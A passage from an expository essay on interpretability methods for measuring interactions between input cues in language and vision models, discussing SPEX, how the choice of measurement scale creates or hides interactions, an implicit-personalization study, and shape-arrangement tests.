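Even so, 100 inputs can require about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a large combination of cues mattered, the combinations made by leaving out one of its cues usually mattered too. The method runs the language model with random sets of inputs masked, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions in the two tasks where the researchers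 tested this.

The regularity doesn't show that the model builds large combinations from smaller ones, because a single indivisible AND would also produce a hierarchy of coefficients. For example, an output that is 1 only when A, B and C are all present has a single Harsanyi interaction, but its Fourier coefficients for all seven non-empty subsets have the same size, 1/8.

Comparison with human judgements can't settle the matter either. Kang and colleagues checked interactions on a question-answering dataset where people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. They scored each interaction by the share of its sentences that people had marked, so an "interaction" of one marked sentence gets a perfect score. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX produces logical combinations. It also notes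 that the tests covered only a few datasets.

Butler and colleagues use their method to find which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how the model computes with them to other methods.

### The same cues on two scales

An interaction can appear or disappear depending on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model assigns log-odds of −4 to an answer when neither cue is present, and each cue adds 3.

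| Cues present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | −1 | 0.269 |
| B only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.36 |

The cues are exactly additive in log-odds, but in probability they seem to reinforce each other strongly. If the log-odds start at −1 instead, each cue alone raises them to 2, and both together raise them to 5. The interaction in probability is then about −0.50, so the cues seem to weaken each other's effects.

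Log-odds are usually the better scale for a network that computes its probabilities from a weighted sum, because they undo the conversion from sum to probability. But they don't undo nonlinear steps in earlier layers, so an interaction in log-odds may still come from an additive code.

### Two identity cues at once

A study of film recommendations shows that the choice of scale can easily affect a conclusion. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave language models conversations with indirect cues to a user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In the two-cue version, two of the user's turns hinted at one attribute and two at another. In each single-cue version, neutral remarks replaced one of these pairs.

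The researchers measured the shift by converting the plot summaries of the recommended films into a vector and calculating its cosine distance from the vector for a neutral conversation. In the three models where they made this comparison, both kinds of cue together produced a shift 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone.

This need not reflect a joint representation of, say, race and gender, because cosine distances do not generally add up. Suppose each cue shifts the neutral vector by a distance equal to that vector's length, in a direction perpendicular to both the vector and the other cue's shift. Each cue alone then gives a cosine distance of 0.29. Both together give 0.42, 28% below the sum of 0.59, even though the combined shift is exactly the sum of the two separate shifts.

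Changes unrelated to identity could have the same effect. Almost any change in wording may lead a model to recommend some different films. If rewording alone produces a distance of 0.2 and each identity cue adds 0.1, the single-cue distances are 0.3 each and the two-cue distance is 0.4. This is a third below the sum of the single-cue distances, 0.6, because that sum counts the effect of rewording twice.

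A second measure in the study, the share of films associated with each identity, supports this reading. For the first attribute in each pair, the four-term interaction on those shares was not significant in any of 90 comparisons and averaged −0.0007. For the second attribute, it was significant in three of 90.

Other comparisons did find a few specific interactions, though only 12 of 405 were significant after correction. In Llama-3-8B, for example, changing the race cues from White to Black raised the share of films associated with race by 0.26 when the other cues suggested a woman, but by only 0.10 when they suggested a man. Because each list has only five films, films chosen for one cue can displace those chosen for another.

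The models' activation for two cues together was partly a weighted sum of their activations for each cue. The sum left about 30% to 42% of the activation's length unexplained, and that remainder could include a joint representation. Yan and colleagues do not establish whether the shortfall in the output comes from this remainder or from later processing.

### Parts and their arrangement in images

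Another test, used in image recognition, keeps the parts of an image and changes only their arrangement. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built a network that could not use the arrangement of distant parts, because it scored small patches of a photograph separately and averaged the scores, much as one might judge a text's topic by counting its words. It still recognised the objects in ordinary photographs surprisingly well.

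In that network, the score for a class is an average over patches, so two patches that don't overlap don't interact in the score, though they can still interact in the probability. The network's success means that high accuracy on photographs is poor evidence that a network combines distant parts, but it doesn't show that other networks work the same way.

Baker and Elder (2022) tested existing networks with silhouettes of animals. They rearranged the silhouettes to disrupt the overall shape but keep the local details. People recognised fewer of the altered animals, but the networks did about as well as before. This suggests that the networks relied on local details.

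*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a harder test, with 72 pairs of images in which the same pieces are arranged to show different animals. People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and chose which of nine animals the image showed. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both images in a pair, so it could never get both right. Some newer vision models use the global arrangement, so the results of 2019 and 2022 no longer hold for vision models in general.

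However, a network can use the arrangement without having a unit for the whole shape. It can add up cues for parts in particular places, as InceptionV1's car neuron does with windows and wheels. To find out whether a network does more than this, an experimenter would have to hide pieces one at a time and in pairs, and measure the interactions between them.

### Different codes with the same outputs

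Even a clear interaction on a sensible scale doesn't show where a network combined the cues. A network can detect "A and B" by applying a threshold to an additive code at its output, or by copying the value of a conjunctive neuron in its hidden layer. Both methods give the same outputs for these inputs, so no experiment on these inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed to include conjunctive neurons, each of which represents an AND of particular inputs and is zero if any of those inputs is masked. An ordinary network with the same outputs would have the same Harsanyi interactions without needing such neurons. Zhang and colleagues accept that their interactions belong to the network as a whole rather than to particular neurons. They take this as a sign that interactions are more fundamental, but it also means interactions can't show whether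 a combination has its own unit.

The absence of an interaction between cues also doesn't rule out a unit for their combination. A network may represent the combination in a middle layer without using it for the output being tested, as a language model did with some pairs of months.

Tests on new combinations can at least narrow down the explanations. A rat could solve negative patterning by counting, responding to one stimulus and not to two, which needs only an additive code and a nonlinear response to the total. *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* tested for this by teaching rats that a third stimulus, C, also signalled food, and then presenting C together with A or B. A rat that counts should respond weakly to these new pairs as well, while one that has learned about the configuration AB should respond more strongly to them.

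The same check would work on a language model. If the words in "cheese cake" interact, an experimenter can compare that interaction with those in unfamiliar pairs whose words have equally strong separate effects. Interactions of similar size would point to a general nonlinearity. If only the familiar pair had an interaction, that would show that the network had learned something specific to the pair, although what it learned might come into play only in its last step.
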